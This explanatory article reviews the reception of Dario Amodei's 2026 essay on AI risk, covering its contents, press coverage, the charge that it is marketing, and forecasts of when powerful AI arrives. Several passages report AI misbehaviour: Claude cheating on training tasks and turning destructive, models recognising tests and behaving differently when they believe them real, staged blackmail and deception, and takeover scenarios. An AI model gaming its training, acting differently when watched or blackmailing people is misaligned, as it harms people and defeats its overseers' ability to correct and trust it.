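# How Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI risk was received

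## What the essay said

Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* is a roughly 20,000-word essay on the dangers of advanced AI and what companies and governments should do about them. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the few companies that build the most capable AI systems, and published the essay on his own website on 26 January 2026. The title comes from the film of Carl Sagan's *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Safety researchers, campaigners for a pause in AI development, journalists, policy analysts, officials and advocates of faster development all objected to something in the essay, sometimes for opposite reasons.

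Amodei and his sister Daniela led a group of former researchers from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in founding Anthropic in 2021 with a declared focus on AI safety. The company sells access to Claude, a family of large language models that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. When the essay appeared, Anthropic's newest model and its coding tools were widely discussed in Silicon Valley, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the law requires it to consider its mission of developing AI safely as well as shareholder returns. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) put its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at US$17 billion, up from US$1.4 billion a year earlier. In November 2026 Anthropic raised US$81.3 billion in the largest stock market debut in history, and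 its value briefly passed US$2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The founders keep 50.1% of the shareholder votes through a single special share. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), took this to mean that they will largely run the company indefinitely.

The 2026 essay, which is about the risks of AI, is a sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*. In that essay, published in October 2024, Amodei described what the world might look like if AI went well, in five areas: physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and government, and work and meaning. His central prediction was a "compressed 21st century", in which AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He was less sure about politics. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, and he proposed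 that a coalition of democracies should secure a lead in the technology and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. He wrote that he usually talked about risks because he thought they were the only thing standing between humanity and a very good future.

### The three rules

Amodei starts with rules for discussing AI risk. One is to avoid "doomerism", by which he means believing that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, thinking about the risks in a "quasi-religious" way. He blames the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 for a backlash that left the issue polarised. Another rule is to acknowledge uncertainty. He writes that AI may advance more slowly than he expects, that the risks may never materialise, and that nothing in the essay "is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood".

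The remaining rule, to intervene "as surgically as possible", underlies most of Amodei's later recommendations. He supports voluntary precautions by companies without hesitation. He is more cautious about laws because they can destroy economic value and bind people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right. He therefore thinks regulation should be simple, avoid collateral damage and impose the least burden that does the job. He draws on Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules on which safeguards it must have before it trains or releases more capable models. He reports that lines that had seemed important in advance often turned out to be silly in retrospect. He sees "a decent chance" that much more significant action will become necessary, but thinks that would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than existed in January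 2026, and enough detail about the danger to write rules that could address it.

### Powerful AI and the country of geniuses

The essay is about a level of technology that Amodei calls "powerful AI" and defines in the same words as in 2024. Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It can use every tool available to a person working at a computer, including the internet, more skillfully than the most capable humans. It can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment remotely. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. He thinks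 such a system could be one to two years away, but could also be considerably further off.

Amodei calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he structures the essay by taking the phrase literally. He asks readers to suppose that a new country appears somewhere in the world in about 2027, with 50 million inhabitants, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist. They think ten times as fast as anyone else, and they might be perfectly obedient or might have motives that are strange to us. He then asks what the national security adviser of a major state should worry about, and gives five answers.

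### The five risks

The adviser would first want to know what the country intends. Amodei thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and his section on "autonomy risks" asks how likely it is to make that choice. He takes a position between two views that he rejects. One is that a machine trained to follow instructions could never do such a thing, which he rejects because developers have already seen their models deceive, cheat and, in staged tests, blackmail. The other is that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power. He argues that training is closer to growing something than to building it, and that it produces odd behaviour for many reasons. Some of that behaviour will be persistent and coherent, and some will be destructive. He therefore thinks nobody needs a specific story of how things go wrong to worry about misalignment, meaning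 AI systems with aims or habits that their makers did not intend.

His most telling example is an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers told Claude not to cheat on its training tasks, but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, then began to behave destructively in other ways. Amodei says the model had come to see itself as a "bad person" and acted accordingly. The researchers fixed this by asking Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the training tasks. Cheating then no longer implied anything about its character. Critics had complained that such experiments entrap a model in artificial situations. Amodei replies that this one used real production training environments, and that ordinary training may contain many similar traps that nobody has noticed.

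Amodei also doubts that testing before release can be relied on to expose a misaligned model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its tests as tests, and another model behaved worse when researchers altered its inner workings so that it took a test for reality. He does not trust well-behaved AI systems to keep the others in check either, because developers across the industry use similar training methods, which may all fail in the same way.

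If the country instead does whatever its customers ask, the danger is that some will use it for destruction. Amodei fears biological weapons most. He argues that the people able to make a plague have rarely wanted to until now, because they tend to be highly trained, with careers and a lot to lose. A model that patiently coached an angry, unskilled person through weeks of laboratory work would give that ability to someone with the motive. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, so the company released Claude Opus 4 and its successors under stricter safeguards. The best counterargument he knows is that few violent people would have the patience for such a project, but he considers their impatience flimsy protection. The essay covers cyberattacks only briefly. Amodei expects AI to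 conduct most of them eventually, but thinks they are much less likely to kill people and that defenders have at least some hope of keeping up.

Amodei is "likely substantially more" worried about the misuse of AI to seize power. In this scenario, a government or company owns the country of geniuses and uses it against everyone else, with swarms of armed drones, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and superhuman strategic advice. He gives the example of the United States, where the government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution. Sorting through the recordings used to be impractical, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he fears, followed by democracies that compete in AI, undemocratic countries that host large datacenters, and AI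 companies. As the head of an AI company, he finds it "somewhat awkward" to include them.

Amodei argues that even a peaceful country of geniuses could wreck the labour market. He repeats his 2025 prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Farm workers replaced by machines could move to factories, but office workers may have no similar alternative, because AI is advancing in finance, consulting and law at the same time and would also be good at whatever new jobs emerged. He also worries about concentrated wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP in his day, equivalent to about $600 billion in January 2026, when Elon Musk already had about $700 billion. Amodei fears that if ordinary people lose their economic leverage, the bargain on which democracy rests may stop working.

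The final category, indirect effects, covers whatever else might go wrong when a century of progress happens in a decade. Amodei's examples include an AI system that invents a new religion and converts millions of people to it, drastic changes to human biology, and people losing their sense of purpose once machines do everything better.

### The remedies

Amodei matches each danger with defences, some for companies and some for governments. Anthropic's main defence is to train Claude on a written constitution, a long document of values used throughout the later stages of its training. The company published a new version in the same month as the essay. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons, but mostly it explains what sort of character Claude should have and why. Amodei compares its tone to that of a letter a dead parent has left for a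 child to open in adulthood. He considers it feasible during 2026 to train Claude so that it almost never goes against the spirit of the document.

Amodei also wants to look inside the models, because good behaviour in tests may not carry over to new situations. This is the aim of interpretability, the science of working out what a neural network is computing and why. He compares it to opening a working watch and finding the part that will break next month. Anthropic's researchers can identify tens of millions of "features" inside Claude that correspond to ideas people would recognise, and they have begun to search new models for signs of deception before release. Anthropic also publishes a report with each model, often hundreds of pages long, on how the model behaves and what might go wrong. Amodei would like every developer to do the same so that companies can learn from one another's problems.

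Amodei does not expect them all to do so voluntarily, so he favours legislation, starting with transparency laws. Anthropic supported two such laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large AI developers to disclose their safety practices and exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. In his view, the disclosures should show how serious the risks are, and legislators could then write narrow rules against whatever the evidence reveals. For biological weapons, he thinks the time for targeted rules "may be approaching soon".

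Amodei wants firmer action on China at once. He argues that the United States should not sell the Chinese government chips, chip-making tools or datacenters, and compares such sales to arming North Korea with nuclear weapons and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He estimates that export controls would hold China back for a few years, which democratic countries could use to build AI more carefully. To address the economic disruption, he proposes progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies, and warns billionaires that if they refuse to support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". He mentions that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

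### Passages that pull in different directions

Most of the dispute that followed came from a few contrasting statements. In the introduction, for example, Amodei imagines a competent official's report on the country of geniuses, and expects it to describe perhaps the most serious threat to national security "in a century, possibly ever". A few lines later he writes that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully.

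Amodei denies that misalignment is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles". But he also describes the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability as plausible and "a recipe for existential danger", and he says the risk is real enough for Anthropic to bear significant costs to reduce it.

Amodei writes that the world is considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than it was in 2023, and he ends the essay with "We have no time to lose." He still thinks it is most constructive to push for limited laws while people find out whether the evidence supports stronger ones. If the evidence proves truly strong, he says, the rules should be proportionately strong.

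Amodei accepts that taking time to build AI safely is in "genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead of autocracies. But he calls stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because other companies would carry on and, if every democracy held back, the autocracies would carry on too. The most he thinks possible is a slight slowdown, using the lead that export controls provide. Even that has met resistance in Washington, which he attributes to the trillions of dollars a year at stake. He writes that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very difficult to restrain it at all.

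## Press coverage and the charge of hype

Few people read 20,000-word essays, so most of those who heard about this one probably did so through the news. Axios received the essay in advance and published the first report on 26 January. The report grouped long quotations under labels such as "Massive job loss", which came first, and "Rising terror threat". The trade press followed by late evening. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) summarised the essay's opening and noted that Amodei was "no fan" of doomerism.

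Fortune followed with two articles on 27 January. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, treated the essay as a warning about national security and plainly described the takeover scenario, in which the imagined country could turn hostile and take over the world, perhaps by building an army of robots or seizing connected devices. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) was more an assessment than a summary. On 28 January a Financial Times story, which The Irish Times ran as *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026), mentioned job losses and bioterrorism first. For Euronews, Desmarais (2026), in *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI threats, Anthropic CEO says*, opened with autocratic governments. Two technology sites, Gizmodo and Futurism, took a sharper tone in *Anthropic CEO Worries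 Humanity May Not be ‘Mature’ Enough for Advanced AI* and Tangermann’s *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He’s Creating Could Ravage Human Civilization*, respectively.

| Outlet | Headline (some shortened) | Risk put first | AI takeover named? | Anthropic's own role questioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | "Anthropic's warning to the world" | Job losses | No | No |
| Fortune (Quiroz-Gutierrez) | "Country of geniuses in a data center" | Threat to national security | Yes | No |
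| Fortune (Kahn) | "…a must-read—but more for his remedies than his warnings" | Biological and chemical weapons | Only as AI escaping human control | Yes: the essay is partly marketing |
| Gizmodo | "Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not be 'Mature' Enough…" | Authoritarianism | Only as "autonomy risks" | Yes: the company keeps building |
| Futurism (Tangermann) | "…AI Tech He's Creating Could Ravage Human Civilization" | Job losses and concentrated wealth | Yes | Yes: Amodei has a financial interest |
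| The Irish Times | "'Humanity needs to wake up' to AI dangers…" | Job losses | Yes | No, though it reports funding talks |
| Euronews (Desmarais) | "'Humanity needs to wake up' to AI threats…" | Autocratic governments | No, only "existential danger" | No |

Amodei's list starts with autonomy risks, but most of these reports started with something else. Axios and Euronews did not mention that he thinks AI systems might try to take over on their own. Semafor's very short item was an exception, putting "the AI itself seizing power" ahead of repression and bioweapons. Kahn complained that headlines had focused on the prediction about entry-level office jobs. None of the seven headlines in the table mentions jobs, though three of the reports put job losses first.

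The coverage conveyed Amodei's risks better than his hedges. Kahn left out the proviso that powerful AI could be considerably further off, and wrote that AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years". The full headline on Quiroz-Gutierrez's article attributed the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners to every AI cluster, but Amodei had only asked readers to suppose that 50 million such minds existed. None of the seven repeated his statement that he did not mean to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". John Herrman did discuss the caveats in *The New Politics of the AI Apocalypse* (2026), published in New York magazine. He thought Amodei hedged in the wrong place, being confident about what AI would do and only half convinced about what anyone should do in response.

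Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on AI's Adolescence* (2026) summarises Amodei's interview with Tom Llamas on NBC's *Top Story* on 27 January. Amodei compared building AI to growing a plant or an animal, and described tests in which Claude had deceived and blackmailed people. He added that all AI models did such things, so far only under laboratory conditions. He also said that Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote code themselves, so Claude was partly designing its own successor. When Llamas asked what he would tell President Trump, he proposed legally requiring companies to publish their safety tests and ending US sales of advanced chips to China. NBC's viewers heard more about AI systems misbehaving than most newspaper readers did. ABC emphasised misuse. Good Morning America's *AI CEO warns governments and companies of bad actors using the tech* (2026) mentioned a chip embargo, transparency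 laws and heavier taxes on big AI companies.

Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, thought the remedies were more newsworthy than the warnings and gave them more space. Amodei had been warning for years about bioweapons, loss of control, unemployment and concentrated power, and he repeated those concerns in the essay in starker language, sometimes with shorter timelines. Among his proposals, he wanted AI companies to steer business customers towards new products and away from simply cutting staff. He criticised rich people in technology who call philanthropy fraudulent or useless, and he suggested that companies might one day keep paying employees who no longer produced anything of economic value. Anthropic was considering several such options for its own staff. Anyone will be able to see within a few years whether the company has adopted one, so it will be easier to hold Amodei to the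 proposals than to most of the warnings.

Gizmodo's article criticized Anthropic in a series of asides. After introducing Amodei's fears about superintelligence, it added, "His company will continue to develop AI, by the way." After the passage about the country of geniuses, it reminded readers that Anthropic is building that country. Another aside mentioned that Anthropic had tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 could help virologists reconstruct a difficult virus, as if this were inconsistent with a fear of bioterrorism, but a developer needs such tests to find out whether its model is dangerous. The article's main argument was that nobody has to build "the doom machine", and that Anthropic undermines its own warnings by continuing to build it. This is a serious objection to the company's conduct, but it is weaker as evidence about what Amodei believes, because someone who expects others to build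 a dangerous machine anyway may sincerely prefer to build it first.

### The sales-pitch argument

Journalists had accused Amodei of using fear as marketing well before January 2026. In May 2025, after he predicted the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs, CNN's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei is positioning himself as an AI truth-teller* (2025) compared him to the head of a soda company announcing that soda-making had become so advanced that it would ruin the global economy. People would assume that such an executive was lying or had lost touch with reality, the article said. It noted that Amodei had cited no research for his figure and had spoken days after a major update to Claude, and it concluded that his warnings felt "more like an ad than a PSA" (public service announcement).

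The new essay immediately revived the charge of hype. Tangermann wrote that AI leaders benefit from frightening investors because they can then present themselves as the solution to a problem they helped create. Quartz acknowledged that the argument might be sincere but called the timing "marketing-grade" because Anthropic had updated Claude's extensions the same day. It counted 12 uses of the phrase "country of geniuses" and described the essay as a positioning statement for the only AI company "worrying out loud".

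J. P. Meyboom made the fullest case that the essay was hype in *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, published in The New Republic in May 2026. Meyboom called the essay "a masterpiece of the form" and "a pitch deck too", noting that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion 17 days after the essay appeared. In Meyboom's account, each of the essay's main claims also served Anthropic commercially. If AI is the most consequential technology in history, investors will want a share of it. If Anthropic is the responsible developer, customers have a reason to prefer it to its rivals. If China is catching up, the next funding round looks patriotic.

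The strongest version of the argument does not assume that anyone is lying. A company that needs tens of billions of dollars must persuade investors that its product will transform the economy. Warning that the product could destabilise civilisation also implies that it is powerful, and sounds more disinterested than a profit forecast. The danger need not deter investors, since their financial losses would not matter if the world ended. The message also appeals to business customers because, as Kahn explained, Anthropic's work to prevent catastrophes makes its models more reliable and easier to control, which companies will pay for. He called the essay both a call to action and "a novella-length marketing message", but said he did not think Amodei was insincere.

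Other critics had applied this reasoning to the whole industry. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, argued that AI firms constantly announce that human-level AI is imminent and have made its effects on society central to their pitch to investors. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, described technology "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to keep humanity safe from it. Amodei's essay fits only the first half of that description. He writes that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor. But he also ranks AI companies among the dangers, suggests that one of them could brainwash its users, and says that ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be enough to control them.

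The critics' evidence from timing is poor. A company that updates its product often will have released something near almost any date. Two days after the essay appeared, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was in talks to raise $25 billion or more at a valuation of $350 billion, and negotiations on that scale take longer than two days. Meyboom's $380 billion is that $350 billion plus the $30 billion raised. If the earlier figure excluded the new money, investors paid the price already under discussion, and the essay did not raise it.

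The charge of hype also rests partly on assumptions about what AI can do, because a motive to exaggerate does not prove that anyone has. CNN supported the charge by describing chatbots as good for summarising documents, writing "dumb emails" and helping children cheat on homework. Tangermann cited critics who thought progress was slowing. Eight months after the CNN article, Kahn reported that AI was writing about 20% to 40% of the code at most businesses, up from almost none three years before. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* complained that several left-wing publications, including The New Republic, treat questions about present and future capabilities as settled because chatbots "predict" the next word. Meyboom avoids this weakness by accepting that the technology is accelerating and that the dangers may be real, and objecting instead that companies profit from describing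 them.

Meyboom also complains that grand scenarios draw attention away from people and places that AI is already affecting, and mentions displaced labour, weakened institutions, and the demand for electricity and water. Amodei's essay offers some support for this, because it lists the water use of datacenters among issues that "aren't actually problems". But it also discusses people whom AI chatbots have driven towards psychosis or suicide, and it accuses some AI companies of "disturbing negligence" about sexualised images of children. The Financial Times and Futurism both reported that accusation and connected it to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, so the essay brought some additional coverage to at least one present harm.

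### What an interested party's warning is worth

Bayes' theorem gives a way to check how much to infer from a seller's motive. A listener starts with some odds that a claim is true. After hearing a statement, the listener should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if the claim were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim were false.

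Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe in the dangers they describe, and an 80% chance that they are opportunists who say whatever attracts investors. Sincere leaders would probably publish a long warning at some point, say with a probability of 90%. If the hype charge is right, opportunists would be just as likely to publish one. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the odds of sincerity stay at 1 to 4. The reader has learned nothing about sincerity from the essay and should not become more worried because of it.

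The reader should not become less worried either. Critics often move from "he would say that anyway" to "so it isn't true", but the second claim does not follow from the first. If Amodei would be equally likely to give the warning whether or not the danger was real, the likelihood ratio is 1, and someone who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% before the essay should still put it at 10% afterwards. To justify a lower figure, a critic would have to show that companies issue such warnings more often when the danger is imaginary. CNN's soda comparison suggests this might be so, because makers of harmful products usually keep quiet about the harm. Amodei told NBC that tobacco and opioid companies had suppressed their own research. If an AI company would warn the public with a probability of 30% when its product was truly dangerous and 60% when it was not, the likelihood ratio would be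 one half, and a 10% belief in catastrophe would fall to about 5%. But some of the scientists who developed nuclear technology and recombinant DNA raised the alarm about their own work and pushed for regulation, as the economics blogger Noah Smith pointed out in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026).

A statement is stronger evidence of sincerity when the speaker risks losing something by making it. For example, sincere leaders of Anthropic might say something likely to lose it a major customer with a probability of 40%, while opportunists, who care only about the money, might do so with a probability of 5%. The likelihood ratio is 8, so such a statement raises the odds of sincerity from 1:4 to 2:1, and the reader who began at 20% should now be at about 67%. The strength of the evidence depends on the loss the company could expect when it spoke, so a company that risks a contract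 and keeps it has given the same evidence as one that loses it.

Even if Amodei is completely sincere, that does not settle whether the danger is real. People who found a company devoted to AI safety are likely to be alarmed whether or not they should be. Someone in Amodei's position might have a 60% chance of being sincerely alarmed if catastrophe were coming and a 30% chance if it were not. A reader who had put the chance of catastrophe at 10% would then raise it to about 18% after becoming certain that he was sincere. If Kahn is right that Amodei had voiced the same concerns for years, the essay gave even less new evidence to readers who had followed him, because they could have predicted most of its warnings.

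These figures are only illustrations, and they apply to the essay as a whole, though some parts are better evidence than others of whether it is hype. An advertiser has more reason to write that AI will soon outthink Nobel laureates than to describe his own product cheating in training and then turning destructive. A cynic could answer that admitting such faults makes the company look honest, and that a model cunning enough to blackmail people sounds impressive. That is possible, but a company with no concern for the truth would have had safer ways to impress investors.

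### Replies to the charge

Smith's article is also the best reply. He imagined a salesman for a "Cursed Microwave" that cooks perfectly but leaves the whole family unable to work, and has a 2% to 25% chance of destroying the human race. The low figure was an estimate by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the high one was Amodei's. Smith said he would show such a salesman out and call the FBI. He thought the AI companies' fears were sincere, and that most people who worked there kept going because they expected someone less scrupulous to build the technology if they didn't. He called the companies' talk of making humans economically obsolete "a huge own goal".

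Anthropic has found much of its success with large companies, however, so Smith's householder is the wrong customer to consider. An employer may hear a forecast that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs as a promise of lower wage bills. Smith himself also suggested a more persuasive pitch, "Our version of our product is less likely to kill you", which is close to the competitive advantage that Meyboom described.

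He also mentioned evidence that does not depend on Amodei's motives. In a 2023 survey of 800 published AI researchers, about a third put the probability of human extinction or a similar outcome at 10% or more. Some of them presumably worked for AI companies, and researchers can make the same mistake, but they are a much broader group than the executives of one company. The survey is therefore better evidence than the essay of whether informed people take the danger seriously.

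Amodei's defenders can also point out that he asks for policies that would tax Anthropic and its backers more heavily, which a pitch to investors does not normally do. jmason.ie's *Dario Amodei’s Warnings About AI Are About Politics, Too* (2026) excerpts a commentary observing that, without the AI, the essay reads like a social-democratic election platform. But these policies would have placed little burden on Anthropic when he proposed them. Kahn noted that Anthropic was still losing a great deal of money in January 2026 and had told investors that it expected to break even by the end of 2028, so a tax on profits would have cost it nothing for years. The transparency laws that Amodei praised require disclosures of a kind that Anthropic already made voluntarily. Whether regulation would also give Anthropic an advantage over its competitors is a separate dispute.

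Amodei wrote that a backlash against AI was brewing, and that job losses and inequality might bring civil unrest. This forecast is slightly better evidence against the charge of hype, because companies rarely tell investors that the public may turn on their industry. But he also used it in his warning to billionaires about taxes, and a company that expects public anger may want to be on record as having warned about it.

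One passage in the essay unintentionally helps the critics. Amodei writes that many people advised Anthropic to stop disagreeing with the government about AI policy, because officials might retaliate. He answers that the company's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it spent speaking out. He means this to encourage other companies, but it also suggests that speaking out had not done Anthropic much harm, at least so far, and a statement that requires little sacrifice is weaker evidence about the person who makes it.

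Meyboom drew a different conclusion from the same proposals. He or she considered transparency laws, interpretability research and progressive taxation reasonable, but argued that someone who truly believed AI might destabilise civilisation within a year or two would demand far more. That inference isn't safe, because a sincere person who feared a backlash against extreme measures would also ask for modest ones, which is the reason Amodei gives. In a June 2026 post, Amodei did ask for more, writing that the risks were now "clearly here" and calling for binding regulation that went beyond transparency. Two days later, Kate Aronoff replied in The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* that he wanted what every chief executive wants, to write his own rules. Meyboom and Aronoff are different writers, and each may have a point. But a reader who takes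 both modest and strong demands as signs of bad faith is no longer testing whether Amodei is sincere.

The statements most likely to harm Anthropic in January 2026 were about politics. Amodei attacked the Trump administration's plan to let China buy advanced AI chips, and when he announced the essay on X he mentioned "the horror we're seeing in Minnesota". On NBC he said that recent events had not made him more enthusiastic about working with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had counted Amodei among the "committed leftists" and "doomers". Anthropic was selling to the same government, and according to Herrman it was already at odds with the Defense Department over how the military could use its models. That dispute later led to a serious penalty when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, as reported in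 CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. An opportunist would have had good reason to stay quiet on these subjects, so the statements are evidence that Amodei will accept commercial risk for his political views. That makes it somewhat likelier that he means what he writes about AI, though it has very little bearing on whether AI will try to take over the world.

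In September 2026 several insiders answered the hype charge. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted a statement that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives and senior researchers choose calm words for the press but express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

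The figure might have worked as marketing, but the admission that there was no plan is unlikely to have. The admission contradicts the image of the responsible developer, which Meyboom had counted as part of the pitch, so it is better evidence of sincerity than most of Amodei's essay.

### What the public made of the warnings

No known survey has measured whether the essay changed anyone's mind about AI or Anthropic, so the remaining evidence on public trust is indirect. The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (May 2026) quoted Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, who said that many Americans, based on the past 20 years of technology, were not convinced they would be among the winners from AI. The article argued that the industry had misunderstood the problem if it thought better messaging would calm people. If Persily is right about the cause, people were judging technology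 companies by their record, and no essay could have done much to restore trust.

Suspicion of Anthropic's motives crossed political lines. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, called another of the company's warnings "an op" intended to bring more government control over the economy, but told its audience to take the concerns seriously whatever the motive. *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026), a post on the blog West Coast Stat Views, recommended an op-ed by the computer scientist Cal Newport about the company's "scary-sounding" reports. According to the post's title, Newport had also suggested that Anthropic deserved a Nobel Prize in marketing.

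Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought Amodei wrote the essay for people who knew the basics, had not thought much about the subject, and were "willing to listen given the source". Smith doubted that a warning about superintelligence could reach the general public, because people rarely believe in a kind of disaster they have not seen. He advised AI companies to talk about terrorists using AI to make a virus, which is easier to imagine.

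People who resign from AI companies to issue a warning give up a salary and often more, so their statements should carry more weight than an executive's. Public attention to them has been inconsistent. Fortune (2026) compared the reach of several such posts on social media. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post saying that safety had lost out to "shiny products" drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, within weeks of Amodei's essay, and his post warning that "the world is in peril" drew roughly 1 million views in 48 hours. In September 2026 a post by Jacob Coxon passed 100 million within days. Fortune saw no obvious change in the argument since Leike's post, and attributed the difference to Coxon's reach and a political climate that had become more open to warnings of an AI apocalypse.

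## The forecast of powerful AI within one to two years

Amodei's best-known forecast is that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further off. Counted from January 2026, the short end of that range falls in 2027. A few paragraphs later he is bolder, and says the rest of the essay will assume "a decent chance" that powerful AI arrives within one to two years and "a very strong chance" that it arrives within the next few. His strongest claim is conditional. If AI's exponential progress continues, which he says is not certain, he writes that it "cannot possibly" take more than a few years for AI to overtake people at nearly every kind of task.

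Amodei has two reasons for expecting powerful AI within one to two years. He and his co-founders were among the first to document "scaling laws", the observation that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks. AI also writes much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up work on the next generation of models. Amodei thinks that within one to two years, a generation of AI may be able to build its successor without human help, so he suspects that extending the current trend underestimates future progress.

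Amodei's forecast that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs covers a longer period, one to five years. He expects powerful AI in much less than five years, but thinks many companies will take years to adopt it. Some people who heard the prediction in 2025 missed the time range and thought he meant that AI was already displacing workers. He agrees that AI probably wasn't displacing workers at that point.

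Other writers besides Kahn dropped the word "could". An online summary, *with the help of MAN-AI*, changed the forecast to "likely within 1–2 years", and the caption of the photo above Kahn's article called the risks "imminent". Mowshowitz noticed that Amodei had written "could" rather than "probably will be". But he worried that Amodei had been less careful elsewhere, including in the previous two weeks, and that people would remember Amodei for a stupid prediction if powerful AI had not arrived by the end of 2027.

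### Objections from people who share his concern

Mowshowitz put the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027 at between 1% and 10%, which he thought high enough to prepare for. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated the chance at about 25% within three years and 50% within eight. Both men are more worried than Amodei about what such systems would do, so they had no obvious motive to play down the forecast.

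Neither objected to the statement that powerful AI could be one to two years away, and Greenblatt explicitly agreed that it could arrive in two. Their estimates conflict with the bolder statements, which received less attention. A 25% chance within three years is hard to reconcile with "a very strong chance" within the next few. Greenblatt thought the "cannot possibly" sentence was wrong because a reasonable extrapolation of the existing trend gives a later date. He estimated that in about five years, AI would complete year-long software projects 80% of the time. Even then it might not surpass the best engineers, and AI is better at software than at most other work.

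Greenblatt also caught a factual mistake. Amodei writes that three years earlier AI struggled with elementary school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. But OpenAI had released GPT-3.5 by January 2023, and GPT-4 followed within a few months. Both could write some code and solve a fair share of elementary school problems. Greenblatt thought the description roughly fitted AI four years earlier, and guessed that Amodei had written a draft a while before publishing. The essay's chapter on jobs exaggerates more, saying that models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all of some engineers' code in only two years. The mistake does not affect where AI stood in January 2026, but it makes progress look faster than it was.

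### From four hours to a working year

Greenblatt's counterexample relies on measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. METR pays skilled people to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%. Task length is measured by how long people take, and AI systems are usually several times faster on the tasks they can do.

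Amodei mentions in a footnote that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about four hours at 50% success. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 500 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about nine times to reach that length.

How long that takes depends on the doubling time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Nine doublings take a little over five years at seven months each, which is close to the historical rate, and three years at four months each, which is slightly faster than the 2025 rate.

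Few employers would keep a worker who failed half of all assignments, so 80% success is a more useful standard. When METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025, the model managed tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo noted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). The 50% horizon was therefore about 5.5 times as long, a difference of two and a half doublings. METR has found that both horizons grow at a very similar rate, so this ratio should stay about the same. If it does, Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of roughly 44 minutes, which needs to double about eleven and a half times to reach a working year.

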